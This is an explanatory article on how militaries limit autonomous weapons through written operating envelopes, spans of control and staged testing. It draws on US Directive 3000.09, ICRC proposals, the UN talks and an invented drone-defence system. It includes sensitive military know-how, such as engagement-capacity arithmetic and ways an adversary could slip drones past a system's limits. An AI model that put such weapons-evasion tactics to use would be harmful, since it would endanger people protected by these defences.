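# Operating envelopes and prior testing as limits on autonomous weapons

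## What an operating envelope is, and which weapons depend on one

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Since about 1980, navies have had autonomous guns at sea that shoot down missiles in the last few kilometres before they reach a ship. Militaries limit autonomous weapons in two main ways. They write down the conditions in which a weapon may work and test it in those conditions beforehand, and they restrict what it may do between human inputs. The written conditions (targets, surroundings, area, time, load) make up the weapon's operating envelope.

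The American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper are the best-known of these close-in guns. Each combines radar, a computer and a rapid-fire cannon. Once the crew switches the gun to automatic mode, it can carry out the whole sequence from detection to firing by itself, which makes it an automated engagement system.

The radar sweeps the surroundings and picks up echoes. The computer joins successive echoes from one object into a track, which gives the object's position, speed and heading. It then classifies the track by comparing it with a stored profile. *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on military AI by the human-factors researcher Schraagen, gives angle of approach and speed as typical criteria, with minimum and maximum limits that the operators set. The decision to fire depends mostly on calculating whether the object will pass close enough to matter, which of several objects will arrive first,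 and when the first will come into range. While the gun fires, Phalanx's radar tracks both the outgoing rounds and the target, and the system corrects the aim. It then assesses the result and either fires again or turns to the next track.

People are left out of this process because the targets move so fast. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers two kilometres in under seven seconds. The crew watches and can shut the gun down, but has little time to do so. The gun will also destroy a friendly aircraft that fits the profile, as Schraagen points out, and this happens without any malfunction.

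### The US definitions

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, noted in a March primer. Many writers instead use the American definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

The definition at the head of this section comes from the directive. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has malfunctioned. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and home in by itself. A fire-and-forget missile therefore counts as semi-autonomous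 if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only the targets the crew chose.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A weapon sent to find any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous, even if a person entered the model an hour earlier.

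On these terms the close-in gun in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, even though it contains no AI. Some official statements about AI are therefore easy to misread as covering all weapons. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This may well be true of the department's AI, but some of its weapons, including the close-in gun, select and strike targets autonomously without AI.

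The directive is meant to prevent unintended engagements, in which a weapon strikes people or things that its commanders and operators did not mean to attack. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Department of Defense wants to keep the probability and consequences of such engagements at "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. Its definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations on the battlefield, as well as broken parts and faulty code.

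These definitions may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It also argues that the definition should cover the software that links sensors to shooters, and that this software should itself count as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for keeping the existing categories and updating them.

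### Envelope and tested region

The word "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of combinations of speed, altitude and load factor (the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight) in which it can fly safely. Engineers draw it as a closed line on a graph. The wing stalls if the pilot flies too slowly for a given load factor, and the structure may break if the pilot flies too fast. Test pilots start well inside the calculated line and work outwards in small steps, and engineers compare the measurements from each step with their predictions before allowing the next.

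A weapon's operating envelope covers the targets it may attack, the surroundings and area in which it may operate, how long it may operate, and how many objects it must handle at once. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must break off or seek more operator input. Commanders must use the weapon in ways consistent with its design and testing.

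The comparison with aircraft makes weapons' envelopes seem somewhat more reliable than they are. If an aircraft behaves well at 400 knots and at 440, engineers have good physical reasons to expect the same at 420. Nobody has an equally good reason to expect that a weapon that works in desert and in forest will work in a village at the edge of a forest. An enemy who learns a weapon's limits will also try to push it beyond them, a danger that the air does not pose to an aircraft.

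Nobody tests a whole envelope. The tested region is the part of the envelope for which there is test evidence. A hypothetical envelope with six conditions, such as weather, terrain and type of target, and five settings for each has 15,625 combinations. A programme of 300 trials that never repeats a combination covers under 2 per cent of them. For the rest, the military relies on the judgement that an untested combination is enough like a tested one.

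Schraagen describes a coalition commander who must decide whether to use an AI-enabled system that another member country developed. The commander asks whether anyone has tested it thoroughly, and the experts say yes. But their answer applies only to the conditions in which the system was tested, which may differ from those on the battlefield that day. Schraagen compares this to self-driving cars, which developers tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona, and he expects the difference between peacetime trials and war to be even larger.

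### Two spans of control

"Span of control" has two meanings in this field. A weapon's span of control is what it may decide and affect between human inputs: which targets, where, for how long and with how many shots. A supervisor's span of control is how many weapons or engagements one person can oversee well enough to intervene in time. A wider span for the weapon does not necessarily mean more work for the supervisor. One munition that searches a large area for hours has a wide span but may give its supervisor almost nothing to do. Twenty guns could easily overwhelm the person watching them, even if each has a narrow span of one burst.

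Narrowing the weapon's span limits the damage from a mistake but does not make the mistake less likely. Suppose a gun takes a friendly helicopter for a missile once in every hundred encounters. If it can fire only one burst before the crew must re-enable it, at most one helicopter can be lost before someone looks again. The error rate is still one in a hundred, because it depends on the profile and the radar, which the limit on shots does not change. Over twenty encounters, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, unless the person who re-enables the gun notices something in time.

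That sum optimistically assumes the encounters are independent, but software tends to repeat its errors. If four helicopters fly in together and one matches the profile, the other three probably do too, so the one-burst limit matters a great deal here. For the same reason, commanders should add up spans across a fleet, because a hundred drones with one shot each and the same classifier can repeat an error a hundred times.

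Limits on area and time work by changing what a weapon encounters, which is what an operating envelope is for. A gun confined to an empty stretch of sea will meet fewer helicopters, but it is just as likely to misjudge any helicopter it does meet.

A supervisor can oversee fewer engagements at once as they speed up. If a weapon leaves eight seconds between alert and shot, and a trained person needs six to check a track, that person can cover only one engagement at a time. Schraagen cites human-factors research by Endsley, which found that the better the automation, the less able people are to take over when they have to.

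### Rules and learned classifiers

How far people can trust an envelope depends largely on how the weapon tells targets from everything else. A rule-based classifier applies conditions that an engineer wrote. In a simple invented example, it treats a track as a threat if its speed is between 200 and 1,000 metres a second, its height is below 500 metres and its course passes within 300 metres of the ship. Anyone with access to the rule can work out what the gun will do for any set of measurements. The measurements may be wrong, and the rule may describe enemy missiles poorly, so that a friendly jet might also satisfy it. But people can read the rule, debate it and find some of its mistakes without testing the weapon.

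A learned classifier has no explicit targeting rule that a person could read. Its developers collect many images or other sensor recordings with labels such as "tank" or "truck", and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the labels. In use, the model gives each new image a score for every class, and the weapon treats the object as a target if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false targets but misses more real ones. In many common designs the scores must add up to one, so an object of a kind absent from training still receives scores for the known classes, and sometimes one of them is high. Schraagen mentions that smaller differences from the training data, such as a slightly different camera angle, can also cause problems. The model can behave in ways its developers didn't expect even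 if it stays fixed after training.

The usefulness of a written operating envelope depends on how the weapon identifies targets. If a gun's computer selects targets by speed and angle, people can state the permitted targets in those terms. For a learned classifier, they write "armoured vehicles, in daylight, in open country", but the model works on pixel values. Tests are the main way to check that the model's behaviour matches the written description.

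### Four families, from narrow to wide

Guns that defend ships and bases have the tightest operating envelope. They attack objects close to the ship or base for as long as the crew leaves them in automatic mode, and they can do everything from detecting a target to firing a second burst without a human. US policy exempts supervised weapons of this kind from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. The exemption also covers networked defence in which the weapon is away from the base it protects, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

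Air and missile defence systems work in a similar way over much greater distances. In automatic mode, the American Patriot and the Aegis system on US warships can go from detection to launch without an operator's input. Aegis crews choose among several firing modes. The targets are still aircraft and missiles, but the surroundings are much harder to operate in because friendly and civilian aircraft use the same sky. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

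Radar-seeking loitering munitions have an operating envelope that tightly limits the type of target but little else. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern over a general area until it detects a radar that meets its criteria, then dives into it and explodes. No human controls the weapon after activation. The target signature is quite specific, since few things other than a radar transmit like one. But the signal carries little information about who is near the radar, and Schraagen accepts that searching a general area raises the risk of collateral damage in populated places.

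Drones that recognise targets by machine learning have the widest operating envelope, and the facts about their use are the least settled. The Ukrainian Saker Scout can reportedly identify 64 types of military object, and *New Scientist* reported in 2023 that Ukraine was using it in autonomous attack mode. NPR found more recently that humans still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in use in Ukraine and Gaza, though this comes second-hand from a November 2026 newsletter, Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. The two accounts may both be right, since one is about what a particular drone has done and the other is about normal practice. Outsiders will struggle to settle the question, because the same aircraft can either home in on a target its pilot chose or choose its own, depending on its software settings.

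In the United States, the Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote in April that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (the most capable general-purpose systems) inside an autonomous weapon. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which use narrower recognition software to identify targets automatically. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. NDTV reported that the targeting doctrine the US military revised in April 2026 describes a future shift from humans initiating actions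 to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen argues that systems can have only "bounded autonomy". The term echoes Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason sensibly within a model far simpler than the world itself. In Schraagen's view, a machine likewise acts on its own only relative to a simplified model of its surroundings, and the real surroundings vary far more than the model does.

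Schraagen prefers the qualified term because he thinks the unqualified one fails under both strict and loose definitions. Kaber's framework, which he takes as the demanding standard, requires an autonomous agent to keep functioning in its environment, perform without help and set its own goals. Taddeo and Blanchard define an autonomous weapon as one able to change its own internal states. Schraagen reads both as calling for systems that learn and govern themselves. On that reading, no weapon in service would qualify, and no responsible commander would accept one that did, because nobody could predict its behaviour. His reading of Taddeo and Blanchard seems too strict, since their definition makes the ability to change its own rules optional, and almost any computer changes its internal states. He considers the US definition too loose because it separates the Harpy from a guided missile, although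 people programme the target parameters of both.

Schraagen distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Platform autonomy is the weapon's capacity to select and engage targets by itself. Mission autonomy covers what the weapon should do and within which constraints, so it sets the bounds of platform autonomy. It belongs to humans, often hundreds of them, from designers and testers to the commander who gives the order. Schraagen would like the debate to move from classifying weapons to enforcing those constraints.

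He is less convincing when he calls the distinction between the Harpy and the guided missile superficial. Someone who fires a missile at a chosen building can examine it first, whereas launching a Harpy means judging every radar in the search area to be an acceptable target, including any that switch on after launch, while relying only on the envelope.

Eggert, who wrote another chapter of the same book, objects that control before activation does not show that control afterwards is unnecessary. A person chooses the class of target, and the machine later picks the individual target, perhaps for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Schraagen answers that such a weapon "would not have been tested properly" and that commanders would not trust it. But he later warns that test conditions may not represent the conditions of use, and that surprise is "continuous and ever-present". If so, a properly tested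 weapon can still pick the wrong target, and his answer to Eggert holds only for the conditions covered by testing.

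## Specifying the conditions a weapon is built for

Testers can check a weapon only against conditions that someone has written down. The people who write them split the mission into tasks, identify the conditions each task depends on, set a measurable limit for each condition, and state what the weapon must do when it reaches that limit. Engineers of self-driving cars call such a specification an operational design domain, and writers on military AI have borrowed the term.

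The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams, recommends deriving formal requirements from the mission early on. The requirements should state which decisions the machine has to make, what it must know to make them, how to judge whether a decision was good, and under which operating conditions it will decide. The guidebook also recommends involving testers from the start, since they will later have to turn the requirements into tests.

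Developers can find the tasks by drawing storyboards of the mission and going through them with the operators. This helps because the document that describes how a force will use a system usually omits a lot that human readers fill in themselves. For example, a gunner can guess that a helicopter coming in low after a firefight is probably carrying wounded soldiers. A machine lacks this background knowledge, so the developers have to write it down.

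### An invented base-defence system

A hypothetical system defends a military base against small drones. It has a radar, a camera and a launcher with 16 small interceptor missiles. It may attack drones that are within 5 km of the centre of the base and flying at 10 to 60 metres a second, and may handle at most eight at once. The crew arms it for 30 minutes at a time, and only if no crewed aircraft are in the zone. When armed, it selects targets and fires by itself while the crew watches.

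The mission is to stop small drones before they reach the base, without hitting anything else. The system performs the same tasks as a close-in ship gun, from detecting an object to checking the result of each shot. Different conditions affect different tasks. Terrain limits detection because trees and low hills hide low-flying drones from the radar. Fog hardly affects the radar but blocks the camera's view, so weather limits classification. Jamming can disrupt both the tracking and the link to the interceptor.

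Some limits follow from others. A drone at 60 metres a second flies from the edge of the zone to the centre in about 83 seconds. Suppose the system deals with one drone at a time and needs 10 seconds for each. It can then finish eight in 80 seconds. In general, the number of drones it can handle, N, must satisfy

N ≤ R / (v × t)

where R is the distance at which the system can start to engage, v is the speed of the drones and t is the time per engagement. With R at 5,000 metres, v at 60 metres a second and t at 10 seconds, the result is 8.3. This leaves very little margin. The eighth drone would be only 200 metres from the centre when the system finished with it, and the designers of a real system would surely want more.

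The number also falls when conditions get worse. If fog keeps the camera from recognising a drone beyond 1.5 km, N drops to two. If the system has to fire twice at every drone, N drops to four. Against drones flying at 10 metres a second, the system has time for 50 engagements but only 16 missiles. So "at most eight at once" holds for drones at top speed only if the air is clear and the system needs just one shot per drone. If the developers wrote the envelope as a list of separate limits, it would permit combinations of conditions that the system cannot handle.

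A fuller specification for the same system might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Condition | Written limit | Who can know whether it holds | Required behaviour at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Uncrewed aircraft under 25 kg | The system estimates this from radar and camera; nobody can confirm the owner or the load in time | Hold fire on doubtful tracks and alert the crew |
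| Target speed | 10 to 60 m/s | The system measures it | Track, but do not fire |
| Simultaneous targets | Eight at top speed, with one shot each | The system counts those it has detected | Engage the eight most urgent and pass the rest to the crew |
| Area | Within 5 km of the centre | The system measures it | Do not fire at anything beyond |
| Running time | 30 minutes | The system measures it | Disarm until the crew re-arms |
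| Ammunition | 16 missiles | The system counts them | Stop and alert the crew |
| Crewed aircraft | None in the zone | A person must check with air traffic controllers | The crew disarms the system |
| Background objects | No friendly drones in the air, no large flocks of birds | A person must check the flight schedule; the radar detects most flocks | The crew disarms the system |
| Weather and light | Rain under 10 mm an hour, visibility over 5 km, day or night | Instruments measure it, but only at the base | Disarm and alert the crew |
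| Terrain | The surveyed site | A person must survey it before installation | Do not use the system elsewhere |
| Electronic interference | Radar noise below a set level | The system measures noise but may miss skilful deception | Hold fire and alert the crew |
| People on the ground | Nobody where debris may fall | Nobody can know in time | Block firing over mapped villages and roads |

The system can reliably measure speed, area, time and ammunition, but these measurements are little help in identifying the target. A helicopter at 50 metres a second is within the speed limit, and so is a light aircraft coming in to land. Only the condition on crewed aircraft protects them, and that depends on a person. The system could listen for transponders, the radios with which aircraft identify themselves, but military crews sometimes switch theirs off. Someone has to keep other aircraft out for the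 whole 30-minute armed period, because a helicopter at 60 metres a second covers 108 km in that time. One that was far from the base when the system was armed can be overhead before the period ends.

Deciding what a weapon should do at a limit can be harder than setting the limit. Breaking off, one of the two responses the US directive allows, is usually the safe choice for an attacking weapon. It is much less safe for a weapon defending a base, because the drones keep coming. If the invented system shut down when it counted a ninth drone, an enemy could disable it by sending nine cheap ones. In the table, the system therefore keeps firing at eight of them, even though nine exceed its design limit.

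### Errors in writing requirements

The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable or poorly defined. A careless specification of the base-defence system could easily have all of these faults. "Defeat drones in all weather" is too broad, and "defeat this one model at 40 metres a second" is too narrow. A specification that leaves out the ninth drone is incomplete. "Do not operate in excessive clutter" is subjective, and "small drone" is poorly defined without a weight or size. "Never fire at a civilian aircraft" is untestable because no finite number of trials can confirm it. Testers need a maximum error rate or a design feature that they can inspect.

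The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without touching other objects. Systems engineers who lack expertise in autonomy tend to make one of two mistakes. Some specify so much that the designer has nothing left to decide and the requirements conflict, because the arm must grasp the tool but is forbidden to touch objects. They may try to fix this with a list of objects to avoid, but no list can include everything that might enter the workspace. Others remove every autonomous behaviour as untestable and keep only a statement too general for a designer to work out what the machine needs.

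Rules for an autonomous weapon can conflict or leave out cases. "Engage every drone in the zone" and "do not fire if a crewed aircraft may be present" conflict when a drone and a helicopter arrive together, so someone has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority. A list of protected aircraft types fails the first time an unlisted type turns up.

Developers may also forget conditions that the machine itself creates. The Department of Defense gives the example of an acoustic communications array that interferes with a sonar. It advises developers to state what the system should do rather than how, set measurable goals, check the requirements for contradictions and record any operational constraints they assumed. Recording these assumptions is probably the most useful step for a weapon. The developers of the base-defence system might assume that the base's own drones stay on the ground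 while the system is armed. If they write this down, a commander who takes over the base two years later can see that the assumption no longer holds. The department does not claim that its methods guarantee success.

### Narrow or broad

Developers can avoid many of these problems by approving the weapon for fewer conditions. A narrow envelope is easier to write and test, but the weapon may be unusable when its owners need it. Suppose the weather at the base is within limits for 70 per cent of the time, the airspace is free of crewed aircraft for 60 per cent, and interference is acceptable for 80 per cent. If these conditions are independent, the crew is allowed to arm the weapon for 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent of the time. The share is probably lower during attacks, because an enemy can wait for fog and bring a jammer.

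A broad envelope would let the crew use the system in fog, under jamming and with helicopters nearby, but the same number of tests would cover a smaller share of the envelope.

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that developers who restrict the operating conditions to make requirements easier to state may still fail to specify the system adequately. It also recommends asking for the minimum capability needed while keeping requirements flexible enough for later changes and unknown failure modes. These two pieces of advice conflict to some extent, and each programme has to balance them.

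One solution is to write several envelopes for one weapon. The base-defence system might handle eight drones in clear weather and two in fog, and need a person's approval for each shot when a helicopter is near. The guidebook describes a similar approach called task-based certification, in which evaluators certify a system task by task and withhold certification where there is too little evidence. Writing several envelopes seems the most sensible approach for the base, but it adds a way to fail, because someone has to notice that fog has come in and change the mode.

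Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, also favour narrow claims, though they write about AI agents in headquarters software rather than weapons. These agents pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources of information. The researchers reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that these do not support broad claims about how such a system behaves as a whole. They think some narrower claims may be supportable once the methods mature. One is that an agent can be trusted only within a "bounded mission envelope", a limited role and context such as planning or giving advice under stated assumptions.

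Nobody can list every situation that such an agent might face, so testers cannot say what fraction of them they have tried. The proposed remedy, taken from automated driving, is for developers to declare an operational space, use it to work out what the system must be able to do, and sample scenarios across it. Testers can then report how much of the declared space they have covered. Richard and colleagues see two obstacles to using this method in command and control. Driving engineers can list weather, road types and speeds fairly well in advance, but a headquarters works in a contested setting that is much harder to describe. It also faces an enemy who is trying to mislead it.

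The base-defence system falls between a self-driving car and a headquarters agent. Its designers choose its sensors and can put numbers on speed and rainfall, but unlike the car, it faces an enemy. One weakness of measuring coverage of a declared space is that the developer chooses the space. A developer who leaves out fog can report very high coverage with no evidence about how the system performs in fog.

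### Limits in law and policy

Without compulsory limits, each developer could specify whatever limits suited its weapon. Governments and humanitarian organisations disagree about which limits should be compulsory.

The US rule on time and area sets no numerical limits, and the Department of Defense does not list the other constraints the rule mentions. The limits only have to match the commander's intentions, so a six-hour search over 500 square kilometres can satisfy the rule, as can a half-hour operation by a base crew. Officials check the design against the rule before formal development begins, as part of the review that most new autonomous weapons need.

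The directive is less exact about AI than about other components. It makes a senior official responsible for "concrete, testable requirements" for all non-AI elements of a weapon. For AI, the corresponding duty is to write testable requirements that put the department's ethical principles into practice. One of those principles calls for explicit, well-defined uses and testing within them, which together come close to an operating envelope. But it does not specify what the definition of a use must contain, and the limits of a learned classifier are usually harder to state than those of a weapon's other parts.

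The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants tighter, legally binding limits on autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC argues that the rules that protect civilians are difficult to follow when a weapon's effects are hard to predict and limit.

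In 2021, the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. For all others, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and on the situations of use, such as allowing them only where there are no civilians. It also called for human supervision with time to intervene. In a working paper for the diplomatic session of August and September 2026, the ICRC (2026) again called for a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and proposed that the rest be allowed to target only objects that are military objectives by nature.

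The invented system meets much of this. It has limits on duration (30 minutes), area (a circle of about 79 square kilometres) and scale (eight drones and 16 missiles), and it does not target people. But civilians may well live within 5 km of the base, so it could fail the requirement on the situation of use.

The ICRC's rule limiting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature is also awkward. Under the law of war, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature, but a shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade arguably qualifies only by use. Read strictly, the rule would let the system fire at purpose-built military drones but not at the cheapest drones the base is likely to face. Drafters could solve this by treating any armed drone as military by nature, but the system would then have to detect whether a drone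 is armed.

### The UN talks

States have discussed these limits for over a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. In 2023, its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) agreed that states should "when necessary" limit the types of targets and the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. These categories are very close to the ICRC's, but each state may judge for itself when a limit is necessary.

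The group then drafted elements of a possible international instrument. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). According to Italy's Permanent Mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), the convention's 128 states parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. The text was not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

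The members then had to decide whether to turn these elements into a treaty. By August, over 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

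The members probably did not agree to start formal negotiations, although ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) describes the outcome that way. The UN's disarmament chief spoke of a mandate to "elaborate", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, while nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). In a UN-transcribed statement on the expert group's report, Turkey said the report's references to control and human judgment do not create legal standards beyond the existing law of war or require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

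Turkey's objection to constant control has merit, because a close-in gun with seven seconds to stop a missile cannot wait for a person to approve each burst. But the objection does not apply to limits on area, duration and scale, which restrict a weapon when nobody can control it from moment to moment.

The argument from existing law is stronger, because that law already applies to autonomous weapons and requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. No single limit in minutes or kilometres would suit both a ship's gun and a radar-seeking munition, so a treaty would most likely list the kinds of limit a weapon must have and leave the numbers to each state. Existing law has no such list, so the treaty would still add something to it. States would have to write their limits down, and others could then ask to see them.

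### Conditions that nobody can specify

Civilian behaviour is the most obvious gap. Developers usually replace it with something they can write down, such as a map of places where the weapon may not fire. The base-defence system could have a no-fire sector over the nearest village. But the map will be wrong on the day the villagers come out to harvest a field that is normally empty. A journalist's drone may have the same size and speed as an attacker's, and the crew has at most a few minutes to find out whose it is.

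Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem with planning software. In one scenario, an agent proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit that protects the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who groups proposals by type would put both in the same class and might test only the harmless one. Similarly, the base-defence system does not distinguish between two drones flying at 30 metres a second, even if one is above an empty field and the other is above a school.

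Surrender is even harder to specify. The law of war protects people who clearly show that they intend to surrender, and people whose wounds have left them defenceless. People may signal surrender by raising their hands, waving a cloth, dropping a rifle or climbing out of a tank, and there is no complete list of such signs. Soldiers also sometimes fake surrender, although the law forbids doing so in order to attack. Nobody has a measurable limit that reliably separates these cases. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would remove much of the difficulty, but a weapon that attacks tanks could still meet a crew that wants to surrender. The base-defence system avoids the problem as long as its targets have nobody on board, which is another reason the condition on crewed aircraft matters.

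An enemy can also exploit the weapon's limits. The Department of Defense expects its weapons to work against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", but developers can write requirements only for the countermeasures they think of. Against the invented system, an enemy could fly a drone at 8 metres a second, just below the minimum speed, or have it follow a medical helicopter into the zone. Keeping the limits secret would help for a while, but the enemy could find many of them by sending cheap drones and watching which ones the system attacks. The developers could lower the minimum speed to 5 metres a second, but the system would then have to distinguish more birds from drones, and its testers would need new evidence that it can.

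## Testing inside the envelope

Testers usually begin with a weapon's parts and end with the whole weapon in the hands of an ordinary crew. The early tests are cheap enough to run in the millions but leave out much of the real world. The late tests are realistic but so expensive that a programme may afford only a few dozen. The Department of Defense accepts in its guidebook on autonomy that no single method provides enough evidence, and it wants testers to combine the results of several in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

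### From single components to exercises

The first tests cover single components, such as a camera or the classifier that sorts its images. Testers run the classifier on labelled pictures that its developers kept out of the training data and count each kind of mistake, such as labelling a helicopter as a drone. These tests can quickly show that a component is too poor to use, but they cannot show that the components will work together. A classifier that makes very few errors is still useless if its answer arrives two seconds late or if the tracker has pointed the camera at the wrong object.

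Testers can do more when the software follows hand-written rules. Software tools can search the source code for inputs that lead to unacceptable decisions. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program never does a certain thing, such as sending a fire command while the disarm switch is on. A proof covers every case in the mathematical model, including cases nobody thought of testing. But the proof applies to the real system only if the model is right, and it doesn't protect against a radar that measures the wrong speed.

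Learned components are harder to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats hand-written programs as ordinary software but describes comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components. These components are unpredictable and developers keep changing them, so testers struggle to generalise from the conditions they tried to those they didn't.

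In the next stage, testers run the weapon's software in a simulated world. The Department of Defense expects fast simulations to examine trillions of scenarios, which is realistic only for software that can run much faster than real time. At 1,000 times real time on 10,000 processors, a trillion one-minute scenarios take about 69 days. Some autonomy software runs properly only at normal speed, and the same work would take 190 years. Testers also run the software in real time on the weapon's own computer to check that it makes decisions soon enough.

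Mixed trials put the real weapon among simulated targets. An interceptor might fly over an empty range while software feeds it the radar tracks of eight simulated attackers. Testers can stage crowded or dangerous scenes this way and see how the real hardware performs. But if the software adds the tracks downstream of the radar, the trial does not test the radar itself.

In *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, US Air Force officers Livermore and Leonard (2020) recommend mixed trials for aircraft. They also recommend installing new autonomy software first in a surrogate, a different and more suitable aircraft. They point out that flight testers traditionally assess the aircraft and assume that the pilot is competent. When software does the pilot's work, testers also have to judge its decisions, much as an instructor judges a student.

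Live developmental tests take place on a closed range, where the test team controls what the weapon encounters and can change one condition at a time to find out why performance drops. Operational tests allow much less control, because a typical crew uses the weapon in a realistic exercise, alongside other units and against people who play the enemy. These tests are the most likely to reveal that a crew misreads an alert or, with the invented base-defence system, forgets to disarm it when a helicopter approaches. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from an American watchdog group, describes operational testing as a check on whether a weapon will be useful in combat. A weapon can fail this check even if it meets its specification. Exercises still leave out real danger and most civilians.

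The Department of Defense recommends alternating between many cheap simulations and a few more accurate live trials. Testers first use simulation to find the conditions in which the system clearly fails or easily succeeds. They then run live trials in the conditions in between, where they learn the most. If the live results disagree with the simulation, the simulation is usually wrong, so engineers correct it and run it again.

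Skipping live trials in conditions where simulation predicts the system will easily succeed saves a lot of money, but if the prediction is wrong, testers may never find the mistake. It would be sensible to keep some live trials for randomly chosen "easy" conditions.

For weapons that are too dangerous to test live and too complicated to simulate credibly, *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) proposes a procedure modelled on the training of hospital doctors. The military first fields only the least risky function, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done if allowed to do more. For example, a gun whose crew approves every shot could log each target it would have attacked by itself, and testers could compare the log with the crew's decisions. This yields evidence from real conditions at little extra risk, but testers don't learn how an enemy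 would have reacted to shots the gun didn't fire.

### Validating the simulator

To validate a simulator, testers use it to predict the results of a live trial, run the trial in the same conditions, and compare both the average and the spread of the results. Suppose a simulated radar detects small drones at 4.0 km on average, and always between 3.8 and 4.2 km. If the real radar also averages 4.0 km but varies between 2.5 and 5.5 km, the simulator makes the weapon look much better than it is, because it never produces a late detection. Testers also check whether the errors cluster in particular conditions, such as rain. Engineers then correct the model, and testers repeat the comparison.

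If a simulator's predictions match live trials in desert heat, that does not validate the simulator for snow. Even within one set of conditions, testers run too few live trials to confirm the predicted rate of rare failures. Suppose the simulator predicts one failure in 1,000 runs, and 16 live trials all succeed. The trials agree with the prediction, but a weapon that failed one time in ten would still have about a 19 per cent chance (0.9¹⁶) of passing all 16. Live trials can therefore confirm how a weapon typically behaves, but testers need simulation mostly for the rare failures that live trials are unlikely to produce.

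Simulated sensor data are another weak point. An artificial camera image may lack the dust and glare of a real one, and a learned classifier may be sensitive to those differences. The Department of Defense recommends running the weapon's actual software in government-owned simulators, separately from the developer. This seems wise, because if a developer trains and tests a classifier in the same simulator, the test cannot reveal the simulator's mistakes.

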